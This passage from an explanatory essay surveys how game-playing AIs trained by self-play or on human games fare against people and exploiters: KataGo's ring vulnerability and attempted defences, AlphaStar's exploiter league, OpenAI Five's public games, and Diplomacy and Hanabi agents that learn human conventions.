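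Kellin Pelrine, a strong Go player on Wang's team, learned the ring attack by studying the adversary's games. Playing without computer help, he won 14 of 15 games against the strongest KataGo bot on the same server. He also won after giving it nine handicap stones, a head start with which a professional would be practically certain to beat anyone. He then beat KataGo and Leela Zero when each ran 100,000 simulations per move. Other people have since used ring attacks against ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai.

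Pelrine played these games unaided, using a strategy that a computer had found. Professionals and enthusiasts had used KataGo since 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, none had exploited this weakness before. Pelrine learned a general plan that he could adapt to different games and programs, so the attack doesn't depend on repeating exact moves that one program answers badly.

### Three defences

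If KataGo loses only because the adversary is unfamiliar, it should recover with practice, and retraining it shows whether it does. Tseng and colleagues tested three defences and trained new adversaries against each defended program. In the table, an adversary's training compute includes the compute used to train any earlier adversary it started from.

| Defence | Attack | KataGo's simulations per move | Attack's win rate | Attack's training cost, relative to the defender's |
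|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added positions, December 2023 network | Ring | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| Same network | Ring | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| Same network | Gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| Added positions, May 2024 network | Ring | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| Same network | Ring | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Last adversary in the series | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Same network | New ring attack | 512 | 81% | 5% |
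| Transformer network | Ring | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

Wu had introduced the first defence himself. Since December 2022, a small share of KataGo's self-play games, at first 0.08% and later a few tenths of a percent, has started from positions that contain rings. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 400 games against KataGo with search. But after Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further against the updated networks, it won 47% of its games at 4,096 simulations. Tseng and colleagues found that another year of training on added positions had not removed the weakness.

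In their *gift attack*, which doesn't use a ring, KataGo lets the adversary capture two stones and then needs to take one back. The rule against repeating a board position forbids this, so one of the adversary's dead groups comes back to life. In the comments on *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the defence experiments, Wu notes that the same shape is common and harmless in ordinary games, where the rule almost never matters. When he changed the rule, the network's predictions didn't change. The mistake is only two or three moves deep, so search corrects it more easily than the ring mistake.

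For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues alternated between training KataGo against the latest adversary and training the adversary against the improved KataGo. After nine rounds, KataGo lost only a few percent of its games to the earlier adversaries. A new ring adversary that had never played the intermediate versions still won 81% of its games at 512 simulations, but only 4% at 4,096. The defence also made KataGo weaker in ordinary play. The original 2022 network won 66% of its games against the defended one, a lead of about 115 Elo points.

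The third defence replaced the convolutional network with a *transformer*, a design in which information can pass directly between distant points on the board. The new program reached the level of top professionals at 32,768 simulations and won two of its three games against professionals. A retrained ring adversary beat it 78% of the time, though that adversary had nearly five times as much training as the transformer. The original adversary, which had never played a transformer, still won 2.5% of games at 512 simulations. Tseng and colleagues report that a hybrid of the two designs, which *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) tested against the ring adversary, was more robust but still vulnerable.

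The transformer result suggests that the convolutional design isn't necessary for the mistake, and that the shortage of examples is the more important part of Wu's explanation. Adding examples is slow because rings differ in size, in the groups inside and outside them, and in how many liberties each group has. Wu says the network generalizes too little from one kind of ring to another, and that each adversary finds one or two of the many remaining mistakes. People hardly notice these variations, because they can save the ring the same way each time.

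### KataGo's defences in 2025 and 2026

Nobody seems to have published an attack on a KataGo network newer than May 2024, so nobody can say with confidence whether the weakness remains. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) still lists the attacks on KataGo among the known imperfections of self-taught programs, but it didn't retest them. The notes for KataGo version 1.16.5, available by May 2026, announce experimental support for training transformers and mention no new defence against rings.

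The added positions have at least made the attack harder for people to carry out. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the research team's website, includes a game in which Pelrine beat the December 2023 network when it played without search. When the network searches more, the attacker must play more precisely, which the website describes as difficult for people to learn.

### Is KataGo superhuman?

A post originally titled *Go has been un-solved* argued that people could now beat the strongest Go programs. Commenters objected that a game is solved only when someone has worked out perfect play, which nobody has done for Go. The author accepted this and changed the title to *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, but kept the main argument. The author wrote that only the result of a game counts, no matter where the winning idea came from, so a chess player who beats Magnus Carlsen with an idea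 found by a computer has still beaten him.

One commenter replied that the attackers had used a lot of computing power and could play as often as they liked against a program that never changed. The commenter thought that someone with a perfect simulation of Carlsen and millions of practice games could probably find a way to beat him too. The original poster agreed that Carlsen must have weaknesses, but expected that only another top player could exploit them.

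Researchers can't stop a grandmaster from learning while an opponent searches for weaknesses, so the closest human evidence comes from Bilalić and colleagues, who found that chess experts played about 600 rating points worse when misleading positions trapped them. KataGo loses to an opponent more than 2,000 points weaker. The comparison is unfair to KataGo, because nobody spent thousands of GPU-days looking for the worst chess positions, but it gives the author's view some support.

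Tseng and colleagues propose a more precise standard, *human robustness*. They imagine an observer who knows everything about the game and can ask an ordinarily skilled person to take over some of the program's moves. If that person would consistently and intentionally get a much better result, the program isn't human-robust. KataGo fails this test because an amateur would save the ring practically every time. The standard doesn't require a program to be perfect, or people to have no weaknesses of their own.

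Targeted training has largely fixed two earlier flaws in self-taught programs, which used to misread ladders and make mistakes in the flying knife, the long corner sequence from Shin's second game. Developers may eventually fix the weakness involving rings too, but up to May 2024, each fix had stopped the known attack and left KataGo open to a slightly different one. KataGo is superhuman in the sense that it would beat any professional who played normally, but in 2024 it could still lose to opponents who used these attacks.

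### Why self-play leaves such gaps

An equilibrium strategy would win at least half of its games against the adversary if the two took turns playing Black. KataGo won 2.7% at 4,096 simulations. If a win counts as +1 and a loss as −1, its average result was about −0.95, so its exploitability is at least 0.95, close to the value of 1 for always playing paper in rock-paper-scissors. Even at 10 million simulations, its exploitability is at least 0.44.

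Some idealised forms of self-play converge on an equilibrium. One is fictitious self-play, when each new version learns the best possible response to the earlier ones. The best response to a player that misjudges rings would include surrounding its rings, so that player would lose games and the next version would have to correct the weakness.

KataGo's training moves the network toward the moves its own search selects, not toward the best possible response. That search relies on the network's own evaluations, so if the network evaluates a ring as safe, spending dozens of moves to surround it scores poorly. In self-play, neither copy of KataGo tries the plan, so the program never loses to it in training. Tseng and colleagues also suspect self-play, mainly because the transformer experiment made the convolutional design a less likely cause, but they haven't shown that another training method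 would remove the weakness.

KataGo can't have learned this weakness from people, since even amateurs handle rings correctly. Training without human games removes one source of overfitting, but a self-taught program still trains against opponents, and they share its blind spots. In one respect, such opponents can be worse to train against than people, who misjudge different things and punish each other's mistakes.

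Unfamiliarity alone doesn't explain the failure, because large rings are rare in human games too. Wu says a notable case comes up in top professional play only every few years. An amateur who has never seen one can still save it by counting liberties, a rule that beginners learn in words and can apply to any shape. KataGo had few examples to learn from and no general rule to use instead. Human experts may therefore cope better than KataGo with some positions that are just as new to them.

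Tseng and colleagues suggest training against a varied population of opponents, or using methods designed to find an equilibrium directly. One way to vary the population is to add opponents trained only to find the main player's weaknesses, which DeepMind had already tried in StarCraft II.

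## StarCraft II and Dota 2: human replays and trained exploiters

AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for StarCraft II, first imitated human games and then trained against a varied pool of agents, including some built to exploit it. OpenAI Five, which played Dota 2, used no human games and relied mostly on self-play. People later found ways to beat both.

In StarCraft II, two players gather resources, build bases and armies, and try to destroy each other's buildings. They act in real time, with about 10^26 possible actions at each step. Each player sees only the areas near their own units, so they must scout to learn the other's plans. Strategies also beat one another in cycles. A player who spends everything on workers loses to an early attack, an early attacker falls behind someone who builds just enough defence, and that defender falls behind a player who spends everything on workers.

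Dota 2 also hides most of the map. Two teams of five players try to destroy the main building in each other's base. Each player controls one hero, chosen from more than 100 with different abilities. A game lasts about 45 minutes.

### How AlphaStar used human games

In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019) describe how DeepMind trained a network to predict players' actions in 971,000 replays (recorded games). The players all had ratings above 3,500, which put them in the top 22%. DeepMind then trained the network further on 16,000 wins by much stronger players. The resulting agent had an average rating of 3,699, better than 84% of ranked players but close to the 3,500 minimum for the first set of replays.

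The network's input also included a summary of a strategy from a human game, listing the first 20 units and buildings the player made, as well as everything else they made. DeepMind could make one network play many different strategies by changing this summary.

The agent then learned from games against other agents, with a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. It stayed close to human play because it received a penalty when its action probabilities moved away from those of the imitating network and, in some games, extra reward for following a strategy picked at random from the replays.

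Vinyals and colleagues explain why this helps using the example of an agent that has learned to fight with ground units. If it builds flying units before it can use them, it loses more often, so training discourages it from building them. It would need to get thousands of actions right before flying units helped it win. An agent that starts from human games can already use both kinds of unit, and the penalty makes it less likely to abandon one before learning to use it well.

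### A league with exploiters

DeepMind trained the agents in a *league*, a growing pool of current agents and frozen copies of earlier ones. The league had three *main agents*, one for each of the game's races (Protoss, Terran and Zerg), which have different units. The main agents played 35% of their games against one another's current versions and 50% against frozen copies, mostly the ones that were hardest for them to beat. They played the other 15% against past exploiters and old versions they could no longer beat.

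Concentrating on the hardest opponents matters when a weakness is rare. An agent that always beats 99 past players but always loses to one other has an average win rate of 99%. If it practiced against past players chosen at random, it would face the one that beats it in only 1% of those games. With DeepMind's weighting, it would face that player in all of them.

DeepMind trained three *main exploiters* to beat the main agents. When an exploiter beat all three main agents in more than 70% of games, or ran out of time, DeepMind added a frozen copy of it to the league and reset the exploiter to the human-imitating network so it could look for a different weakness. Six *league exploiters* searched for strategies that would beat the whole league. The main agents kept learning from their losses, unlike KataGo, which was frozen during the first attacks on it. Training took 44 days and produced almost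 900 players.

### What each part added

Vinyals and colleagues tested versions of AlphaStar with parts removed. The tests used one map and one race, and stopped after 10 billion steps. In the table, each row from the third onward adds something to the row above it.

| Version | Rating |
|---|---|
| No human data | 149 |
| Imitation only | 936 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 1,020 |
| With the penalty for leaving human play | 1,400 |
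| With strategies sampled from human games | 1,540 |
| With main exploiters | 1,693 |
| With league exploiters | 1,824 |

On this scale, a program that does nothing is rated 0, and the game's own "very easy" computer opponent is rated 418. Without human data, AlphaStar rated below that opponent. When it started from human games, reinforcement learning added only 84 points unless DeepMind also kept the agent close to human play.

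The test opponents had all learned from human replays, so the agent without human data may have done badly partly because their play was unfamiliar to it. That can't explain most of the gap, because the very easy opponent hadn't trained against the test opponents either. The short training is a more serious limitation, because it may not have given self-play enough time to discover good strategies.

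The exploiters added 284 Elo points, which corresponds to winning about 84% of games under the usual formula, or 67% under the variant printed in the paper. Some of the test opponents were league exploiters from the full training run, which may have favoured agents that had practised against similar ones. But exploiters also made the league as a whole much harder to exploit. Its performance when both sides choose their best mix of agents rose from 6% to 62%.

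Another test showed that a single rating can miss an agent's weaknesses. An agent trained by plain self-play was rated 1,519, almost as high as the 1,540 for one trained on a mixture of self-play and games against past versions. But the self-play agent's lowest win rate against its past versions averaged 46%, compared with 71% for the agent trained on the mixture.

Vinyals and colleagues also kept 17 strategies out of the league's training and found that the main agents beat more of them as training went on. But the researchers had chosen these strategies by hand from human play, so the test provides little evidence about strategies that people don't use.

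### Ten wins and a loss against professionals

In December 2018, before DeepMind developed the full league, an early version of AlphaStar beat two professionals 5–0 each. Dario "TLO" Wünsch normally plays Zerg but had to play Protoss. Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz was one of the ten strongest Protoss players in the world.

TLO and MaNa both described something like an unfamiliarity effect. In *Have Hope, Humanity*, Newcomb (2019) quotes TLO defending MaNa's performance by saying that AlphaStar "plays completely different than a human" and that MaNa had no experience with it. PCGamesN lists odd choices AlphaStar made against TLO, such as building far more workers than usual and failing to wall off its base early. In DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), MaNa said he had realised how much his play "relies on forcing mistakes and being able to exploit human reactions", which is close to the overfitting hypothesis.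 But he also said that AlphaStar's style was surprisingly human.

Neither player had much chance to adapt. Korzekwa (2019), in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, notes that they faced a different agent in every game, so a weakness they found in one agent might not have existed in the next.

Speed is another possible reason for the losses. AlphaStar averaged about 280 actions a minute, fewer than MaNa's 390, and DeepMind concluded that it had won through better decisions. But many of a professional's actions are repeated clicks that achieve little. Korzekwa looked at five-second bursts during fights, where speed matters most, and found that professionals usually peaked at 200 to 350 actions a minute, while AlphaStar reached almost 500 or more in every win over MaNa, with perfect accuracy. AlphaStar also received information about everything its units could see on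 the whole map at once, while people have to move a camera. These advantages would have helped against any opponent, so they are part of the strength gap.

On 24 January 2019, MaNa beat another version of AlphaStar in a live game. This version had to move a camera and had trained for only seven days. According to The Escapist's *Human Ingenuity Beats AI's Machine Precision*, AlphaStar was marching a large army towards MaNa's base when he flew two units into AlphaStar's base. They were too weak to do serious harm, but AlphaStar turned the whole army around to deal with them. MaNa flew them away, waited for the army to leave again and repeated the raid. AlphaStar kept turning back until MaNa had built an army that could beat it.

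Korzekwa suggests three explanations: the camera, the short training, and a flaw that the earlier agents may have shared. He favours the first two, because this version seemed worse at handling events in different places, and agents with a similar amount of training had lost 94% of their games to the ones that beat MaNa. But DeepMind estimated this version's rating at over 7,000, about the same as theirs, so short training alone is not a convincing explanation. That estimate came from DeepMind's internal leaderboard, though, and might not have reflected the version's strength against people.

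MaNa's raids were a common human tactic known as harassment, so a lack of examples in the human data doesn't explain AlphaStar's loss. AlphaStar had probably copied many games with such raids, but copying an ordinary defence doesn't teach an agent to notice that the same tactic has worked three times. Further training could also have weakened the defence if its opponents there rarely used these raids. We can't tell from one game which of these happened.

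### AlphaStar on the public ladder

DeepMind tested the later, league-trained AlphaStar on Battle.net, the game's online service, which matches players of similar strength. AlphaStar now had to use the in-game camera and could take at most 22 actions in five seconds. TLO, who had joined the project as a consultant, thought these limits made the games fair.

AlphaStar's ratings were 6,275 with Protoss, 6,048 with Terran and 5,835 with Zerg. On average, these ratings put it in Grandmaster, the top league, and above 99.8% of about 90,000 ranked players on the European server. It won 61 of its 90 final games. TLO's rating was about 6,335, so AlphaStar had reached the level of a good professional only with Protoss, and it was not the best player in the world.

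DeepMind hid AlphaStar's identity, so opponents couldn't prepare for it. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that the test didn't measure how easily people could exploit AlphaStar in repeated games. They found that its win rates against players of different ratings fitted the rating system's predictions, just as human players' did. But this doesn't rule out that opponents played worse because AlphaStar's style was unfamiliar. If they all played 100 rating points worse, AlphaStar's rating would be about 100 points higher, and the predictions would still fit.

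Some players worked out which accounts belonged to AlphaStar. Scientific American's *AI Beats Top Human Players at Strategy Game StarCraft II* reports that three accounts had played exactly the same number of games over a similar period, and DeepMind had to start switching accounts. According to Korzekwa, recordings that players believed were of AlphaStar contained mistakes that skilled people rarely make. It trapped its units behind its buildings, crowded them into dangerous bottlenecks and stuck with strategies that weren't working. The AI researcher Dave Churchill told Scientific American that AlphaStar was still vulnerable to strategies it hadn't seen before.

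Professionals also thought that AlphaStar had found good ideas of its own. In DeepMind's second *AlphaStar* post (2019), Diego Schwimer called its play "unimaginably unusual" and questioned how much of the game professionals had explored. The human data evidently hadn't confined AlphaStar to human strategies, even though it was penalized during training for departing from them.

### OpenAI Five: learning without replays

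OpenAI began with one-on-one Dota 2. In August 2017, its program beat several leading professionals, but one of them won a game by buying a magic wand, a healing item, unusually early (OpenAI, *More on Dota 2*, 2017). The program had never played anyone with an early wand and misjudged the fight. OpenAI then added early wand purchases to its training.

OpenAI then let visitors at a tournament play more than 1,000 games against the program, and the visitors found three ways to beat it. They could lure the small computer-controlled soldiers called creeps into chasing them around the map until the program's tower fell, or buy items that gave an early speed advantage. They could also land several difficult attacks at the very start, but this took so much skill that it is weaker evidence of an unfamiliarity effect.

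OpenAI Five, the program for the full team game, used five copies of one network, each controlling a hero. It played 80% of its training games against its current version and 20% against older ones (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019, *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*). OpenAI randomized the heroes and items to prepare it for a wider range of situations, but did not train separate exploiters.

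The program still relied on human knowledge. The researchers used their own experience of Dota 2 to choose rewards for gathering resources and other useful steps, and they wrote fixed rules for buying items. The rewards made learning easier than it was for AlphaStar when it trained without human data and had little guidance beyond the final result.

In August 2018, OpenAI Five lost to paiN Gaming, one of the world's top 18 teams, in 51 minutes, and to a team of Chinese stars in 45. OpenAI's *The International 2018* (2018) says the program had a good chance of winning for the first 20 to 35 minutes of both games. OpenAI had changed an important rule only six days before the first match. Under the old rule, each hero had its own invulnerable courier, a unit that delivers items, and the program had learned to attack constantly because the couriers kept bringing supplies. Under the new rule,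 each team had one courier that the enemy could kill. OpenAI didn't think the change caused the losses and blamed insufficient training and software bugs. But the change may have mattered, because the program had little time to unlearn a style built around the old rule.

On 13 April 2019, after ten months of training, OpenAI Five beat the world champions, OG, 2–0. It surprised people by spending gold early to bring dead heroes back immediately, which human teams seldom do, according to Player.One. Both teams had to choose from 17 heroes instead of 117, and the match excluded items that let a player control several units, so OG couldn't use much of what they knew about the full game. OpenAI Five could act every 0.13 seconds and received all the visible information at once, while people have to click around the map to find it. Berner and colleagues didn't think this difference in information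 was a significant advantage.

### A few teams that kept winning

From 18 to 21 April, OpenAI let anyone play against the program, partly to see whether creative play could exploit it consistently. The program played 3,193 teams and won 7,215 of 7,257 games, or 99.4%. But opponents abandoned 3,140 of those games, sometimes before play had really begun. Excluding them, the program's win rate was 99.0%.

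Only 29 teams won any games. The first was Alpha Red, a professional team from Thailand, according to ONE Esports. One team won ten games in a row. Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019) reports that three other teams won three in a row, but by OpenAI's totals the other 28 winning teams shared 32 wins, so at most two of them could have won three.

ONE Esports writes that the team with ten wins consistently used *split-pushing*, attacking buildings in different parts of the map instead of gathering for one big fight. OpenAI Five was very good at team fights, so split-pushing may have kept it from the kind of game it played best. MaNa's raids similarly forced AlphaStar to respond to a threat far from its army.

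Ten wins in a row are unlikely to be luck. A team with a 50% chance per game would win ten straight only about once in 1,000 attempts, and a team with a 74% chance would do so 5% of the time. The world champions had just lost both their games to the same program, so a small advantage in general skill is a poor explanation. The team had probably found a weakness. But split-pushing is an established human strategy that demands skill, and GamesBeat reports that the players who beat the program had a high average rating of 6,500. Nobody showed that a weak team could win by split-pushing, as a weak adversary did with its own strategy against KataGo.

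*Our New DoTA-Playing Overlords* quotes a claim that nobody found the kind of easy trick that defeats bots with hand-written rules. But the public event lasted only four days, and OpenAI had decided to retire OpenAI Five from competition. Players had used KataGo for years before researchers found its weakness with rings, so four days of games are weak evidence that OpenAI Five had no similar weakness.

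### What human games covered and missed

In StarCraft II, human games gave AlphaStar a wide range of workable strategies that it might otherwise have discarded or never found. Human games had helped AlphaGo's search in a similar way.

OpenAI Five shows that replays aren't necessary to beat professionals at a complicated video game, but it practiced far more than AlphaStar did in the test without human data. Berner and colleagues report about two million frames every two seconds for 180 days, or roughly 16 trillion frames. The program acted on every fourth frame, so it made about four trillion decisions, several hundred times the 10 billion steps in AlphaStar's test. The steps aren't exactly comparable, but the difference is so large that AlphaStar's test doesn't rule out mastering StarCraft II through self-play.

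But replays contain few examples of recovering from mistakes that people don't make, such as trapping an army behind its own buildings, and no examples of useful strategies that nobody has tried. The exploiters helped with some of these gaps, but they also started from the network that imitated people, so they were more likely to find weaknesses close to human play than a plan as strange as the one that beats KataGo. The adversary that learned that plan started from random weights.

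## Diplomacy: when self-taught agents and human-trained agents meet

A program could win at Go, StarCraft II or Dota 2 even if its play looked strange. In Diplomacy, a seven-player board game, players rarely win without help from rivals, and a player whose moves make no sense to the others will have trouble getting that help, even if the moves are good.

The board is a map of Europe with 75 provinces, 34 of which are *supply centres*. Each player starts with three or four centres and one army or fleet for each, and the first to hold 18 centres wins. Players write their orders in secret and reveal them at the same time. A unit can hold its position, move to a neighbouring province, support another unit's move or defence, or carry an army across water. Attacking a defended province usually takes support, which may come from another player's unit. The support counts only if it exactly matches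 the other unit's move.

In the full game, players negotiate between turns and may break their promises. The *no-press* version bans messages, so players can signal only through their orders, for instance by supporting a neighbour's unit.

If the survivors agree to a draw, researchers usually score each player as the square of their number of centres divided by the sum of everyone's squares. Three survivors with 17, 10 and 7 centres would score 66%, 23% and 11%. Seven equally good players would average 14.3% each, which is the baseline for every Diplomacy score below.

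### Two workable alliances

Suppose Italy and Russia can take a centre from Austria if one attacks it and the other supports the attack. The attacker gains 2, the supporter gains 1 and Austria loses 3. If both attack, they block each other, and if both offer support, there is no attack to support. The table gives Italy's gain first, then Russia's.

| | Russia supports | Russia attacks |
|---|---|---|
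| Italy attacks | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Italy supports | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

"Italy attacks, Russia supports" is an equilibrium, because either player would drop to 0 by switching alone. So is "Russia attacks, Italy supports." Suppose everyone in a club follows the first convention and a newcomer follows the second. Both players offer support when the newcomer plays Italy, and both attack when the newcomer plays Russia, so the newcomer scores 0 either way. Club members average 1.5 with each other. In a club that followed the second convention, the newcomer would average 1.5 and a visitor from the first club would score 0.

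The newcomer's strategy is also part of an equilibrium, but with more than two players, that doesn't guarantee a good result. A real game of Diplomacy contains many such choices, including which province to attack and which neighbour to trust.

### SearchBot, which learned from people

In *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search*, Gray, Lerer and colleagues (2020) describe SearchBot, an agent they built at Facebook's AI laboratory. They first trained a network to imitate above-average players in a collection of 46,148 online games. On each turn, SearchBot uses this network to find each player's most likely orders. It then computes an approximate equilibrium among those orders for that turn, assuming that everyone will play like the network afterwards.

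SearchBot averaged 26.6% in 116 anonymous games against people on a popular website, and ranked 17th of 901 players. Gray and colleagues also invited the top two finishers at the 2017 world championship to play alone against six copies of a bot. The experts averaged 39.1% against DipNet, an earlier imitation agent, but only 5.7% against SearchBot. All of that 5.7% came from the five games they played as France, out of 35.

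### How DORA learned without human games

The same laboratory then trained an agent, DORA, without human games (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021, *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*). The main difficulty was the number of possible moves. A unit has 26 legal orders on average and a player may control up to 17 units, so a player often chooses among more than 10^20 combinations in one turn.

DORA uses one network to propose combinations of orders and another to predict the players' final scores. On each turn of self-play, it samples 250 combinations per player and keeps the 50 most likely. It then looks for an equilibrium among them with *regret matching*. This method repeatedly plays out the turn, keeps a running total of how much better each option would have done, and chooses options with larger totals more often. DORA chooses its orders from this equilibrium, apart from occasional random exploration.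 It then trains the first network to match the equilibrium's choices and the second to match the equilibrium's predicted scores.

This process can't learn a good move that the first network never proposes. In one game, DORA missed the Austrian replies that would trap and destroy its French army. Only two of more than four million legal combinations of orders would do so, but human players found them quickly. Bakhtin and colleagues therefore had DORA take a promising combination, change the orders of a few neighbouring units at random, and add the best variation to its list if it beat the current equilibrium. In the two-player version of the game, this raised the agent's rating from 927 to 1,023. Sampling random combinations raised it only to 956, since almost all of them are useless. The final agent proposed the Austrian reply unaided.

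### Superhuman with two players

The two-player version keeps the full map and rules, but only France and Austria take part. DORA played 26 games against five top players, including the one ranked first on the website. It averaged 78% after a correction for luck, and 66% as France, the much harder side. The humans had been allowed unlimited practice games against it, so unfamiliarity is a weaker explanation for their losses than for Lee Sedol's.

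DORA was still easy to exploit. An agent trained only to beat a frozen copy of it won 90.5% of their games, or 85.8% when DORA also searched for extra moves during play. KataGo also combined superhuman results with a large exploitable weakness. The weakness is less surprising in Diplomacy, where players move simultaneously and must vary their choices in the right proportions to stay unpredictable. An agent trained to exploit a fixed opponent doesn't need to balance its own choices this way.

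### Seven players, and two-way failure

In the seven-player game, Bakhtin and colleagues placed one agent among six copies of another. They also tested a hybrid that started from networks trained on human games and then learned through self-play. During self-play, the original human-trained network kept proposing the moves.

| One copy of | Among six copies of | Average score of the one |
|---|---|---|
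| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| DORA, first run | DORA, second run | 7.5% |
| DORA, second run | DORA, first run | 3.2% |
| Hybrid | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| SearchBot | Hybrid | 0.5% |
| Hybrid | DORA | 3.2% |
| DORA | Hybrid | 2.2% |

If strength alone decided these games, the better agent would score above the 14.3% baseline among six copies of the worse one, and the worse agent would score below it in the reverse test. The results for the hybrid and SearchBot fit that pattern, but SearchBot and DORA each scored below the baseline among six copies of the other. However, DORA's shortfall is only about twice the standard error, and SearchBot did far worse among DORAs than DORA did among SearchBots.

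The two DORA runs are better evidence. They used the same method with different random seeds, so there is no reason to expect a large gap in strength, yet each did badly among copies of the other. A gap in strength could explain one doing badly, but not both. The most likely explanation is that each run produced its own conventions for who attacks, who supports and who is left alone.

Six identical agents do not shut out every outsider. Among six DipNets, DORA scored 22.8% and SearchBot scored 49.4%, so an outsider can do well if it is strong enough or can predict the group. SearchBot can predict DipNet because both learned from human games.

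Some of DORA's trouble with human-like agents was probably due to weak play. The seven-player DORA used smaller networks than the two-player one, even though the seven-player game lasts four to five times as long. An early version scored only 3.5% against six SearchBots, and brief further training with the search for new moves raised that to 8.0%. If DORA's only problem had been its conventions, better exploration shouldn't have helped this much.

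The hybrid's score among six SearchBots moved in the opposite direction, falling from 36.3% after 50,000 training updates to 28.4% after 300,000. A version that could also update the network that proposes its moves dropped to 20.5% after 100,000 updates. Self-play at first made the hybrid much better than the human-trained agents, but further self-play made it worse at playing with and against them. This is the clearest sign in Diplomacy of self-play overfitting, since the agent started with human conventions and lost some of its ability to use them.

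### Penalising departures from human play

One remedy is to let the agent look for better moves but charge it for leaving human habits. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, have each player i choose a strategy π to maximise

expected score(π) − λ × D(π ‖ τ),

where τ is a network trained to imitate people and λ is a weight. D is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another:

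D(π ‖ τ) = Σ π(a) × log(π(a) / τ(a)).

The first term rewards good results. The second is zero if the agent plays exactly like the imitation network, and grows as the agent shifts probability to moves that people rarely choose. With λ = 0 the agent ignores human habits, and with a very large λ it simply imitates them. If the other players' strategies are fixed and Q(a) is the expected score after move a, the best compromise gives each move a probability proportional to

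τ(a) × exp(Q(a) / λ).

Suppose people choose a usual move 90% of the time and an unusual one 10% of the time, and the unusual move would raise the expected score by 2 percentage points. With λ = 0.1, the agent plays the unusual move 12% of the time. With λ = 0.01 it does so 45% of the time, and with λ = 0.001 almost always. At λ = 0.1, the unusual move would have to raise the expected score by 20 points for the agent to play it 45% of the time. The agent therefore follows human custom when the options are about equally good, as with the two alliances between Italy and Russia, and abandons it when following it would make the expected score much lower.

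AlphaStar's training included a similar penalty, mainly to keep useful strategies from disappearing. In Diplomacy the penalty also helps the agent predict the other players, because its search applies the same formula to them. Jacob and colleagues found that with λ = 0.1, the agent predicted human orders as accurately as pure imitation and scored 1.4 times as much against six copies of the imitation network. DORA's first choice matched the human order only 29.1% of the time.

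Imitation networks in chess, Go and Diplomacy also tend to play worse than the people they copy, probably because people look ahead and the networks don't. Search corrects this flaw. When Jacob and colleagues added a short search that stayed close to the imitation network, accuracy at predicting professional Go moves rose from 57.8% to 58.5%. The gain is small, but it suggests that people calculate some of the moves that look like habit.

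### Diplodocus among people

Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, added this penalty to self-play training to produce an agent called Diplodocus. It treats the other players as a mixture of types, with values of λ from 0.0001 to 0.1, so some keep closely to human habits and others mostly play for the best result. After the first turn, Diplodocus chooses its own moves with λ = 0.0001. At that value even a tiny expected gain outweighs the penalty for departing from human play, so the agent must use the human games mainly to predict what others will do and to estimate what positions are worth when people play on from them. On the first turn it uses a larger λ, which makes its openings look more human.

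Two versions of Diplodocus were among four agents that played in a tournament of 200 games with 62 people, from beginners to experts. Each game had six people and one agent. The people knew that an agent was playing but not which country it had. Another of the agents, BRBot, had learned the best response to an imitation network. The table ranks by Elo the 43 people and agents that played at least five games.

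| Agent | Games | Average score | Standard error | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 50 | 27% | 4 points | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 50 | 26% | 4 points | 3 |
| BRBot | 50 | 23% | 4 points | 6 |
| DORA | 50 | 13% | 3 points | 32 |

Diplodocus played at least as well as the experts in this group, but the margins of error are too wide to show that it beats the best humans or even BRBot. Its lead over DORA is more certain, at nearly three standard errors. DORA, which had never seen a human game, scored 13%, within half a standard error of the 14.3% baseline. That is far below the 78% it scored against top players in the two-player version, but it still did about as well as an average participant.

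Three experts then reviewed games without knowing which agent had played them. One wrote that DORA "seems to misjudge what humans are likely to do", citing a game in which its Turkey kept expecting Russia not to attack. The same expert noted that DORA made no allowance for revenge. Another said that it attacked too many neighbours at once without considering that this would turn them against it. These are failures to understand people, but the experts also criticised its tactics, and one saw avoidable blunders even when it was working alone. Their judgments varied a good deal; two thought Diplodocus-Low was the strongest agent, while the third called it very weak.

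Messages make the problem of conventions harder. Bakhtin and colleagues point out that an agent learning to communicate through self-play would almost certainly not end up speaking English. Meta's next Diplomacy agent, Cicero (2022), played the full game with messages and relied on a language model trained on human text.

### Hanabi: what a hint means

Players in Diplomacy are also rivals, so it is hard to tell bad cooperation from bad play. In Hanabi, a card game, everyone wins or loses together. Players can see each other's cards but not their own, and can give only a limited number of hints to help one another play cards in the right order. A hint about a card's colour might mean "play this now" to one pair and "keep this" to another.

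*Language Instructed Reinforcement Learning for Human-AI Coordination* (2023) describes several strategies that were all optimal in self-play, although people would find one clearly easier to work with. The researchers trained Hanabi agents to follow plain-language instructions, and people coordinated with the agents much better when they knew the instructions. Explaining a convention to the human partner can evidently replace some of the work of training the machine on human conventions.

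Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning*, used the Diplomacy remedy instead. Training an agent to be the best partner for an imitation network doesn't fully solve the problem, because the agent may overfit to this model of people by finding odd moves that make the network play better but only confuse a real person. To reduce this overfitting, they improved the imitation network with search, so that it represented players of different abilities, and penalised the agent for departing from human play while it learned to partner that network.

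The imitation network averaged 19.7 points out of 25 when paired with itself. The improved model averaged 22.7 with itself and 23.3 with the trained agent. In tests with people of varied ability it had never played with, the agent did better than human experts did with similar partners. Experts who played with it repeatedly also scored higher than they did with an agent trained on plain imitation.

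### Overcooked: which cook does what

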